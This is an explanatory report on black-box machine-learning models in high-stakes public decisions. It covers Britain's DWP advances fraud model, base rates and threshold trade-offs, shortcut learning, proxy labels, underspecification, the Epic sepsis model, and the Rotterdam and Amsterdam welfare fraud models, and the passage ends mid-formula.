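# Black-Box Machine Learning in High-Stakes Decisions: Hidden Failures and Wrongful Lockouts

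## What a black-box decision system is and the two ways it can be wrong

A black-box decision system is a computer system that sorts people, messages or requests using a trained model whose reasoning its users cannot follow. A trained model is a program whose decision rule is derived from examples rather than written by hand. For instance, a fitting procedure can take a large file of old insurance claims, each marked honest or fraudulent, and find the combination of details that best separates the two groups. The program then applies that combination to new claims. Public bodies use such models to choose whose benefit claims to check. Security software uses them to decide which messages, log-ins or network connections to block, and face-matching models unlock phones and doors. A wrong output may cause someone to lose a payment or an account, or to spend a night in jail.

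The best-documented uses are in public services. Gilman's *Code and Consequences* (2026) describes predictive models that help US officials look for benefit fraud, choose which allegations of child abuse to investigate and set bail. It also lists facial recognition among the tools that agencies now use to watch benefit recipients. Denmark's benefits agency was reportedly using about 60 models to look for fraud in 2019, according to Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024). The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits in Britain, had one machine-learning model in live service at scale in July 2025, according to its own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). In 2026 it was testing another to pick benefit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

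An automated decision system can be opaque to the people it affects even if it does not use machine learning. Michigan's MiDAS system accused over 40,000 people of unemployment-benefit fraud between 2013 and 2015, and they could not see how it worked. Gilman judges that it was, by all appearances, a rudimentary set of rules that compared records and searched for discrepancies. With a trained model, even the builders may be unable to state the decision rule.

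### One request, from old records to appeal

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances before paying them. The model is a good example because DWP has published an official record of it, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Universal Credit is a British state benefit. New claimants wait for their first payment, and those who cannot wait may ask for an advance. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

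The model is trained on past requests. Each has an outcome on file, which serves as the label, the answer the model learns to predict. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes the training data as records of past fraudulent claims. DWP refers more loosely to historic outcomes, which may be only what an official decided at the time. If an official wrongly refused an honest request and nobody corrected the file, the training data would label that request as fraud. Outsiders cannot check how often this happens because DWP withholds the datasets, their size, their completeness and how it cleaned them, citing the law-enforcement exemption in the Freedom of Information Act.

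DWP used these records to train a binary classifier, a program that sorts cases into two classes, here "high risk of fraud" and "not". That much is public, but the model's architecture, version and even its name are secret.

When a new claim arrives, the benefit system sends its details to the model, which returns a risk score, the probability that the claim is fraudulent. Somebody has to choose a threshold for that score, and Counsel explains that claims above it go to DWP staff for review.

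The system refers high-risk requests to a DWP employee, who looks at the available information and approves or declines each advance. DWP mixes these requests with a control group of randomly chosen ones and does not tell the employee the score or that a model generated the referral. The purpose is sound, because an official who knows that a model flagged a claimant may look for signs of guilt. But it also means that the employee who decides the case cannot tell the claimant why it was referred.

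A claimant who is refused an advance may apply for another, and the underlying benefit claim continues separately. The claimant may also appeal through the ordinary route, since DWP has no separate process for cases the model selected. The appeal reviews the official's decision, but offers no obvious way to challenge the model's score.

A few outsiders have seen, or tried to see, more than claimants do. The Independent Monitoring Authority, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens living in Britain, met DWP and looked at classified material. It was assured that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, but it could publish only that assurance, not the evidence for it (IMA, 2026). DWP also withholds the number of requests it scores. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, Big Brother Watch estimates that the number is almost a million a year.

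Members of Parliament can also struggle to get information about these systems. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups that equality law protects. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contained none of those numbers. Lilian Greenwood, answering for DWP, wrote that the department does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. That is consistent with the Advances model only if an official's check on an advance before payment does not count as a fraud investigation of the claim.

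### Where the opacity comes from

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Most of the later argument uses this definition. Amnesty International reserves the term for systems whose inner workings are unknown even to their designer. Rudin's broader definition is more useful for people affected by a decision, because they can't see how the model works whether it is incomprehensible or proprietary.

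The cause of a system's opacity matters a good deal to anyone who wants to fix it. In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished opacity caused by secrecy, by technical illiteracy and by the complexity of the models themselves.

The owner of a model chooses whether to keep it secret. A company may want to protect a product, and a public body may fear that fraudsters would adapt to any rule they could read. DWP gives the second reason for its new trial, telling IBTimes UK that some criteria must stay confidential to protect the integrity of the benefit system. That worry is reasonable, but it is a much stronger reason to hide the exact criteria than to hide how many people the model scores. The owner can end the secrecy through disclosure, either to everyone or, as with the Independent Monitoring Authority, to a trusted few.

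A model can be too complex to understand even when it is fully disclosed. A deep neural network, the kind of model behind most image recognition, passes its input through many layers of arithmetic with a huge number of fitted values, and a caseworker would learn nothing from a printout of those values. Even a full list of inputs leaves much unknown. DWP assured the watchdog that nationality is not a risk factor, yet DWP also found that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals. Both can be true, since other details of a claim may correlate with nationality. DWP had to measure the model's outputs to find this pattern, because a list of inputs would not have revealed it.

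Burrell's remaining cause, technical illiteracy, arises because reading code is a specialist skill. It does the most damage when the body using a model also lacks that skill. Gilman reports that American states often know little about the systems they buy, and that vendors respond to questions by claiming trade secrecy. Such an agency cannot answer a claimant's question honestly even if it wants to, and cannot tell whether the vendor's own tests were any good. DWP's record lists no third-party involvement in the Advances model, so its difficulty is not that it bought a product it doesn't understand.

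These causes can occur together. An agency may buy a very complex model from a vendor that keeps it secret, and have nobody on staff who could read it. Removing any one of these obstacles would still leave the claimant unable to understand the decision.

### Readable models, explanations and black-box attacks

An interpretable model is simple or structured enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Its three rules predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. Machine learning produced this model from data, just as it produces a neural network, but a defendant could check it in a few seconds and point out that the court had his age wrong. People may still disagree about whether the rules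 are fair, but they can all see what the rules are. Interpretability comes in degrees, and what counts as readable depends on the field.

A post-hoc explanation leaves the original model opaque. A separate method explains the model's output afterwards, typically by building a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A bank customer might read that the model marked her down for late credit-card payments, but that describes the simpler model and may not describe what the original computed. This possible mismatch is one reason Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start.

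Security researchers use "black box" in yet another sense. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker can send inputs to a model and observe its outputs but has no access to its code, its fitted values or its training data. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has all of these. Both terms refer to what the attacker knows, not to whether the owner understands the model. Rudin's three rules would be open to a black-box attack if they ran behind a web page that showed only their outputs, while a thief with a stolen copy of a neural network could mount a white-box attack on it even if no one understood how it worked.

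### Two errors and one threshold

Any system that sorts cases into "stop" and "let through" can be wrong in two ways. It can let through a case it should have stopped, such as a fraudulent claim or an impostor, or stop a case it should have let through.

The term "false positive" can be confusing because "positive" means different things in different fields. In fraud screening, a positive is a suspect case, so a false positive is a legitimate person, message or request that the system wrongly flags. In face matching, a positive is a match, so a false positive lets the wrong person in. It is clearest to use "false positive" for legitimate cases that are wrongly flagged and "false rejection" for an identity check that refuses someone who is who they claim to be. Both errors stop a legitimate case, and when either one denies a legitimate user access to a service, the result is a wrongful lockout.

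The harm from a false positive depends on what happens after the flag. For advances that the model flagged and an official then approved, DWP reports a median delay of one day compared with automatic approval. That is mild, though a day without money still matters to someone asking for an emergency advance, and the figure excludes any honest claimant whom the official refused.

Raising the threshold on a fraud score means the system flags fewer honest people but misses more fraud, and lowering it does the reverse. A face match works the other way because its score measures resemblance instead of suspicion, so a higher threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine users. Moving a threshold only trades one error for the other, and an agency needs a better model or better information to reduce both at once. Because missed fraud costs the agency money while a false positive harms the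 claimant, choosing the threshold is a policy decision about who bears the mistakes, even when a technician makes it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The base rate, the share of all cases that really are what the system looks for, strongly affects how often a flag is correct. In an invented example, an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 3% are faulty. Its model catches 80% of the faulty claims and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

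The model flags 2,400 of the 3,000 faulty claims. It also flags 5% of the 97,000 sound claims, which is 4,850. About two-thirds of the agency's 7,250 flags are therefore wrong, even though the model has not malfunctioned. Sound claims so outnumber faulty ones that flagging 5% of them produces more flags than catching 80% of the faulty ones.

Other thresholds, with equally invented error rates, give other mixtures:

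| Threshold | Faulty claims caught | Faulty claims missed | Sound claims flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (catches 60%, flags 2% of sound claims) | 1,800 | 1,200 | 1,940 | 52% |
| Middle (80% and 5%) | 2,400 | 600 | 4,850 | 67% |
| Low (95% and 15%) | 2,850 | 150 | 14,550 | 84% |

Going from the middle threshold to the low one catches 450 more faulty claims and flags 9,700 more honest people.

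If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of faulty cases caught and *f* the share of sound cases flagged, the share of flags that are right is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). With a base rate of 30% and the middle threshold's values for *c* and *f*, only about one flag in eight would be wrong. The same model's flags can therefore be quite reliable when it screens claims that are already suspicious, but unreliable when an agency runs it on everybody.

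Real base rates in this field tend to be low, and officials know them only roughly. According to the UK Parliament, DWP estimates benefit fraud at 2.2%. DWP measures fraud as a share of money paid, not of claims, so this figure is only a rough substitute for the base rate, but using it would raise the invented model's share of wrong flags to nearly three in four. For advances, DWP estimates fraud and error at between £0 and £60 million out of £0.8 billion, or 0 to 7.5% by value. Across that range, the invented model's share of wrong flags falls from 100% to about 44%.

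This is also why DWP's headline result, that its model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than random selection, is hard to interpret alone. Suppose it means that officials refuse flagged requests three times as often as randomly chosen ones. If they refuse 3% of the random requests, they would refuse 9% of the flagged ones, and the other 91% would be fit to pay. The model would still be a real improvement on random selection. IBTimes UK cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab in which only 21% of reviews in DWP's wider Universal Credit programme found a payment error, though those reviews don't test either model.

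Overall accuracy, the figure people most often ask for, does not show any of this. At the middle threshold, the invented model handles 94,550 of the 100,000 claims correctly, or about 95%, but a program that flagged nobody would be 97% accurate.

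## How a model can pass its tests for the wrong reasons

Developers usually test a model on held-out records, which they set aside before training. Because the model was not fitted to these records, it will do badly on them if it has merely memorised its training examples. If it does well, developers conclude that it has learned something general.

When developers pick the held-out records at random from the same file as the training records, a good score is evidence that the model will do about as well on future cases of the same kind, with the same kind of label. But the score doesn't show how the model reached its answers. A rule that gives right answers for a bad reason in the training records will usually do so in the held-out records too.

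Medicine has the best evidence on this, because hospitals record what happened to patients after the model scored them. Medical studies often report accuracy as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The AUC does not depend on the score threshold for an alert, so a hospital can't tell from it how many of its alerts will be wrong.

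### Shortcuts

In the mid-1990s a US research project trained several kinds of models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that gives each input a weight and adds up the results. The project still chose logistic regression for use on patients because of a rule about asthma, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

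Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would send asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

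A held-out test can't reveal this fault. The asthmatics among the held-out patients had also gone to intensive care, so the asthma rule makes predictions for them more accurate. A model without the rule would probably score slightly worse, so a developer who picks the model with the best score is more likely to pick one with the fault.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which held 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Their model adds up a separate curve for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, and a doctor can look at every curve. It had the highest AUC of the methods they compared, about 0.86 against 0.84 for logistic regression. It had also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but the researchers could see this in a single graph, which they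 could delete or redraw.

The study documents the asthma rule only in readable models. Nobody found it inside the neural networks, though the story is often told as one about them. The project's researchers inferred that the networks must have learned the rule because the less accurate rule-based method had. That inference is plausible, since logistic regression learned the rule too.

Images contain many more patterns that a model can use. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined a kind of neural network that several groups had reported to be very accurate at finding COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They gathered their data the same way those groups had. The COVID-19 images came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from websites and figures in scientific papers, and the other images came from a collection of more than 112,000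 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections, even in cropping or lettering, would therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly.

The network did well on held-out images from the same two collections, but it lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals in Valencia, Spain. To see what it relied on, the researchers took one image with COVID-19 and one without, and swapped the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The swap multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. Hardly any of 1,000 random patches of the same size changed the output as much. This test used only one pair of images, but other tests also suggested that the network relied on the markers, and on the position of the patient's shoulders.

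The network may also have learned some real signs of disease, since its output sometimes depended on the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that these signs account for only a minority of its performance.

They also tried to fix the problem by taking both kinds of image from the same Spanish region, but a network trained on those images still did badly elsewhere. Simpler models showed the same drop. Testing at another hospital exposed the problem, but this can miss a shortcut that works in both places. For example, if men made up more of the COVID-19 patients at both hospitals, a network could gain accuracy at both by recognising men.

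Better data can remove particular shortcuts. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), researchers trained models to check COVID-19 X-ray collections for specific shortcuts. Sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in a dataset released by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Such a check covers only the shortcuts that somebody thought to look for. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), shortcut learning is a major reason for the lack of clinically viable X-ray models that a review found one year into the pandemic. Shortcut learning is not limited to COVID-19 or to certain model designs, and adding more data does not necessarily solve it.

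### Proxy labels

Sometimes an organisation wants to predict something that its records don't contain. A hospital may want to offer extra nursing and appointments to the patients who need them most, but databases don't record need directly. The developer has to train the model on a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for need.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for its extra-care programme, and it asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th.

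The developer had trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. This seemed reasonable, since sick people tend to cost more and insurers keep careful records of costs. The model did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

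However, at the same score the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. Blood pressure readings and blood tests showed the same gap, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses could not fully explain it. The gap arose because Black patients received less care for the same illness. With the number of chronic conditions held equal, their care cost $1,801 a year less than White patients' care, and the model treated the lower spending as lower need.

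The researchers then simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who would be Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A held-out test would have missed all this because the held-out records also use cost as the label. The test measures how well the model predicts cost, and the model predicted cost well. Greater accuracy would not have helped, since a perfect forecast of costs would reproduce the unequal spending.

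Obermeyer and colleagues found that changing the label helped. They trained new models on two-thirds of the data, without using race, and tested them on the remaining third. Among patients with the top 3% of scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% were Black when it predicted active chronic conditions. Both models predicted both outcomes reasonably well, so a developer who compared only their accuracy would have seen little sign of this difference.

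The doctors who made many of the enrolment decisions corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose randomly among patients with similar scores, a difference small enough to be chance. If the patients with the most predicted illness at each score had been chosen, 26.9% of those enrolled would have been Black.

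The same problem can arise in fraud screening. If the labels are officials' past decisions, as they may be in DWP's Advances model, a prediction that repeats an official's mistake will score as correct on the held-out test.

### Underspecification

A developer could choose a sensible label, remove every known shortcut and still end up with an unreliable model by chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, much as many pairs of numbers add up to ten.

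In a hypothetical file of old benefit claims, nearly everyone who had recently changed address had also changed phone number. A model that relied mainly on the address change could get almost the same test score as one that relied mainly on the phone number change. The two models would give different results for a claimant who had changed only her phone number, but the file contains too few such people for the test to reveal the difference.

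What decides between the two models may be trivial. Training a neural network typically starts from random values, which a number called the seed determines. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image-recognition network 50 times on the same data, changing only the seed. They then tested each version on ordinary held-out photographs and on damaged copies of them:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between the 50 versions |
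|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

All the versions did worse on the damaged photographs, some much worse than others. Their scores varied well over ten times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A developer could not have used scores on ordinary photographs to pick the version that held up best on damaged ones, because the two sets of scores showed no clear correlation.

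Even on the ordinary photographs, two versions with nearly identical accuracy gave different answers 16% of the time on average, though in some of these cases both answers were wrong. If a benefits model behaved like this, whether it flagged a particular claimant could depend on a random number.

The researchers found similar variation in models meant for real use. They trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, and these varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Ten versions of a skin-disease model appeared to vary more for one of the darker skin types, but the researchers describe that result as exploratory. They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. All scored between 0.87 and 0.90 for accuracy. They varied more in how closely their associations of jobs with men or women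 matched the actual share of women in those jobs, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

Underspecification is a different problem from the asthma rule, which any method that fits the records closely is likely to learn. When training is underspecified, one of the equally accurate models may well behave as the developer wants, so choosing a better-behaved model need not reduce accuracy. The difficulty is finding that model, which takes additional tests designed around the conditions in which the model will be used.

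In 2020, the problem persisted in a larger image model trained on far more pictures. The model was more accurate on every test, but its versions still varied several times more on some damaged photographs than on ordinary ones. None of these experiments included the much larger vision and language models of 2026, so they can't show how much those models vary. The limitation of the held-out test still applies to them, because a test can't be used to choose between models that score the same on it.

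### Distribution shift

A model can also fail because the people it is used on differ from those in its training data. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which offers a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed and validated the first version on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

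In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They measured an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients who developed sepsis. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's probably came from the label. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores the model gave after treatment began. Singh criticized Epic's definition of sepsis as imprecise but did not accuse the company of miscalculating. The model also took antibiotics as an input, and an order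 for antibiotics can reveal that a doctor already suspects an infection. The model's best-known failure therefore involves a proxy label, a possible shortcut, and whatever was different about Michigan's patients.

A later study separates these causes better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and applied one clinical definition of sepsis to all of them. The original model ran silently in the background at each site. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites, even though its weights are fixed, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) notes. Since the model and the definition were the same at every site, the range has to come from differences between the hospitals, their patients and their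 record-keeping. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an even wider range in earlier outside tests, from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Held-out data from the same hospitals as the training data can't reveal this kind of failure. Even 405,000 encounters from those hospitals provide little evidence of how the model would perform at a hospital that treats different patients or orders tests at different times.

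Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the fixed weights with a large collection of decision trees, adopted the clinical definition of sepsis and let each health system tune the model to its own records. Wong and colleagues found that it beat the first version at every site. Their results still varied a good deal, even with the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

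| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of patients with sepsis | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% |

A threshold that suits one hospital can be badly wrong for another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but four out of five of its flagged patients did not have sepsis, largely because sepsis was so rare among its patients.

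Wong and colleagues suggest that the model performs worse on patients who develop sepsis during a complicated stay, who are more common at the specialist centres, than on those who arrive with it. The figures may also somewhat overstate the model's performance. The new model was already sending alerts during the study, so it could have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. They also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count.

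Epic introduced a more complex model, changed the label and added local tuning at the same time, and the study can't separate the effects of the three changes. The more complex model may account for part of the improvement. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### What opacity adds

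Each of these faults can also occur in a model that people can read. Logistic regression learned the asthma rule just as the rule-based method did, but the pneumonia researchers could find the asthma weight and change it from negative to positive. They also knew of ways to repair the neural networks, such as retraining them without the asthmatic patients, but rejected the networks because they could not tell what else was wrong with them. For example, the networks might also have learned that pregnancy was protective if pregnant women had received extra care.

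The data supported that worry. Twenty years later, the readable model showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. AAAS's 2017 conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease. The original rule-based system had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody in the 1990s had known to look for these patterns.

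Readable models can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. This is a large part of Rudin's case that bias is easier to detect and debate in them. But it only works if the reader knows the subject well enough to see that something is wrong. A doctor would be suspicious of a model in which asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, but a fraud investigator might see nothing odd in a rule that flags people who have recently moved house, even if the rule came from years of unfair suspicion.

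Reading the model would not have been enough to expose the cost label either. Even a simple, fully published formula for predicting medical costs could have looked sensible. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had data that outsiders seldom get: the model's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health. For this kind of fault, disclosing the label and letting researchers compare it with real outcomes matter more than the form of the model.

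The first sepsis model was opaque mainly because its owner kept it private. It was a logistic regression, a type of model that people can often read. A doctor with a list of its inputs could have asked why antibiotics were among them before a hospital started using it. DWP's Advances model is also secret, so claimants cannot check it for something like the asthma rule.

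## Welfare fraud scoring: what was found when models were opened

Few agencies let outsiders examine their fraud models, but two Dutch cities have. Rotterdam gave journalists the model it had used to pick welfare recipients for investigation. Amsterdam gave them several versions of a model it was developing to screen new welfare applications. Rotterdam's model was too complex for a person to follow, while Amsterdam chose a readable one and tested it for bias before relying on it. Both cities eventually withdrew their models.

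### Rotterdam

Rotterdam has about 30,000 people on welfare. From 2017 to 2021 a model ranked them by risk score, and the city investigated those at the top, an average of about 1,000 a year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements. Others received home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead the city to cut or end a person's benefits or demand a large repayment.

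The city built the model with help from the consultancy Accenture. The model consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine tests, such as whether the person is a woman, and assigns a value based on the results. Each new tree is built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and the program combines all 500 values into a score between 0 and 1. Anyone could follow a single tree, but nobody can keep track of 500 trees drawing on 315 inputs, which ranged from age and neighbourhood to caseworkers' comments on a person's physical appearance.

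Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* explains how the investigative newsroom obtained and tested the model. The city released the model and its code after nearly two years of requests and negotiation. It refused to release the training data and sent charts of the data instead, but the file behind the charts also contained the records, without names.

The reporters made two copies of these records, listing everyone as a man in the first and as a woman in the second. They changed nothing else and ran both copies through the model, so any difference between the scores could only come from the gender input. They tested the other inputs the same way, one at a time. They also compared the scores of the real men and women in the file, which shows the combined effect of gender and the other characteristics that tend to go with it.

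The reporters treated the top tenth of scores as high risk, as the city did. When they changed only gender, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score as high risk. About 20 inputs concerned language, and changing them all from good Dutch to poor Dutch made people about 2.2 times as likely to score as high risk. Age was the most important input, and changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.56, with younger people scoring higher.

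The two kinds of comparison sometimes gave very different results. Parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as expected from their share of the records. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the parents' extra risk therefore came from other details that tend to go with having children, such as having been in a relationship. Traits could also have a large effect in combination, and a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to score as high risk as a single Dutch man.

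This method shows which traits changed the model's scores, but not whether those changes were justified. The reporters did not have the outcomes of the investigations, so they could not check whether women with high scores had broken the rules as often as men with the same scores. Changing one trait also creates some improbable profiles, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The reporters repeated the tests on artificial records and got mostly similar results.

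Other evidence suggests that the model was poor at predicting who had broken the rules. According to Rotterdam's internal documents, it was only 50% more accurate than random selection. Random checks found that about 21% of recipients had broken the rules, deliberately or not. If "50% more accurate" means that investigations found breaches 50% more often, the model raised the rate to about 32%, and about two in three of the people it selected had done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the city's accuracy chart, called the model "essentially random guessing".

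The training data partly explain this. They came from earlier investigations, which officials had started for many reasons, including anonymous tips and campaigns aimed at particular groups. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, a far higher share than in the welfare population. The model's harsh treatment of young people was based on only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

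The city's code included a script to check whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores. Rotterdam confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had not used the script. The city said that similar internal checks eventually found bias. Officials changed the model's inputs four times but could not remove the bias, and they suspended the model in 2021. Rotterdam accepted the journalists' overall findings and agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

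### The childcare benefits scandal and Amsterdam's answer

Amsterdam began designing its model in 2019, the year a national scandal over childcare benefits became public. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021.

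Officials used a machine-learning model as one of several ways to choose parents for investigation, and critics objected that it took account of income and Dutch nationality. How large a role the model played in the scandal remains unclear, and Lighthouse Reports describes it cautiously. People often describe the scandal as the work of an algorithm, and O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, calls it a prime example of a statistical model built to recover as much money as possible with no protection for the accused.

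Amsterdam's officials wanted to show that a city could score welfare applications for fraud fairly. A caseworker looks at each new application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who find no wrongdoing in more than half of them. A model called Smart Check would do this initial screening instead of the caseworker. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of faulty applications and save €2.4 million a year.

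Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a readable kind of model that adds up a separate effect for each input. Its 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided details such as postcodes that can reveal someone's ethnic group. It consulted its data-protection officer and the firm Deloitte, and both approved. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates objected that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

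Amsterdam trained its model on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

In the first realistic test of its model, Amsterdam ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The model did not use nationality or gender as inputs, so the bias must have come through other details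 that correlate with them. Someone reading the model could not have seen this bias without knowing how those details differ between groups.

The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

### Why the fairness measures disagree

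Whether the first model was biased against non-Dutch applicants depends on which errors one counts. Lighthouse Reports give separate figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. Scaled up to 10,000 applicants in each group, they come to:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that deserved investigation | 5,971 | 4,702 |
| Sound applications | 4,029 | 5,298 |
| Applications the model flagged | 5,304 | 3,458 |
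| Correct flags | 3,536 | 2,088 |
| Wrong flags | 1,768 | 1,370 |
| False positive rate (share of sound applications flagged) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The first two rows can be calculated from the published percentages. Their values are far higher than the share of applicants caseworkers normally flag, which suggests the figures come from the city's file of past investigations.

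The model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58% of Dutch ones. Among applicants with sound applications, non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to be flagged. However, flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The last row of the table can therefore be used to defend the model and the row above it to criticize it, both accurately.

The two measures divide the same wrong flags by different totals. The false positive rate divides them by the number of sound applications, which was smaller in the non-Dutch group. The share of flags that were wrong divides them by the number of all flags, and the non-Dutch group had many more correct flags. Both differences come partly from the base rate of unsound applications, which was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones.

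As before, let *b* be the base rate, *c* the share of faulty cases caught and *f* the false positive rate. The number of wrong flags for each correct one is then

(1 − *b*)/*b* × *f*/*c*.

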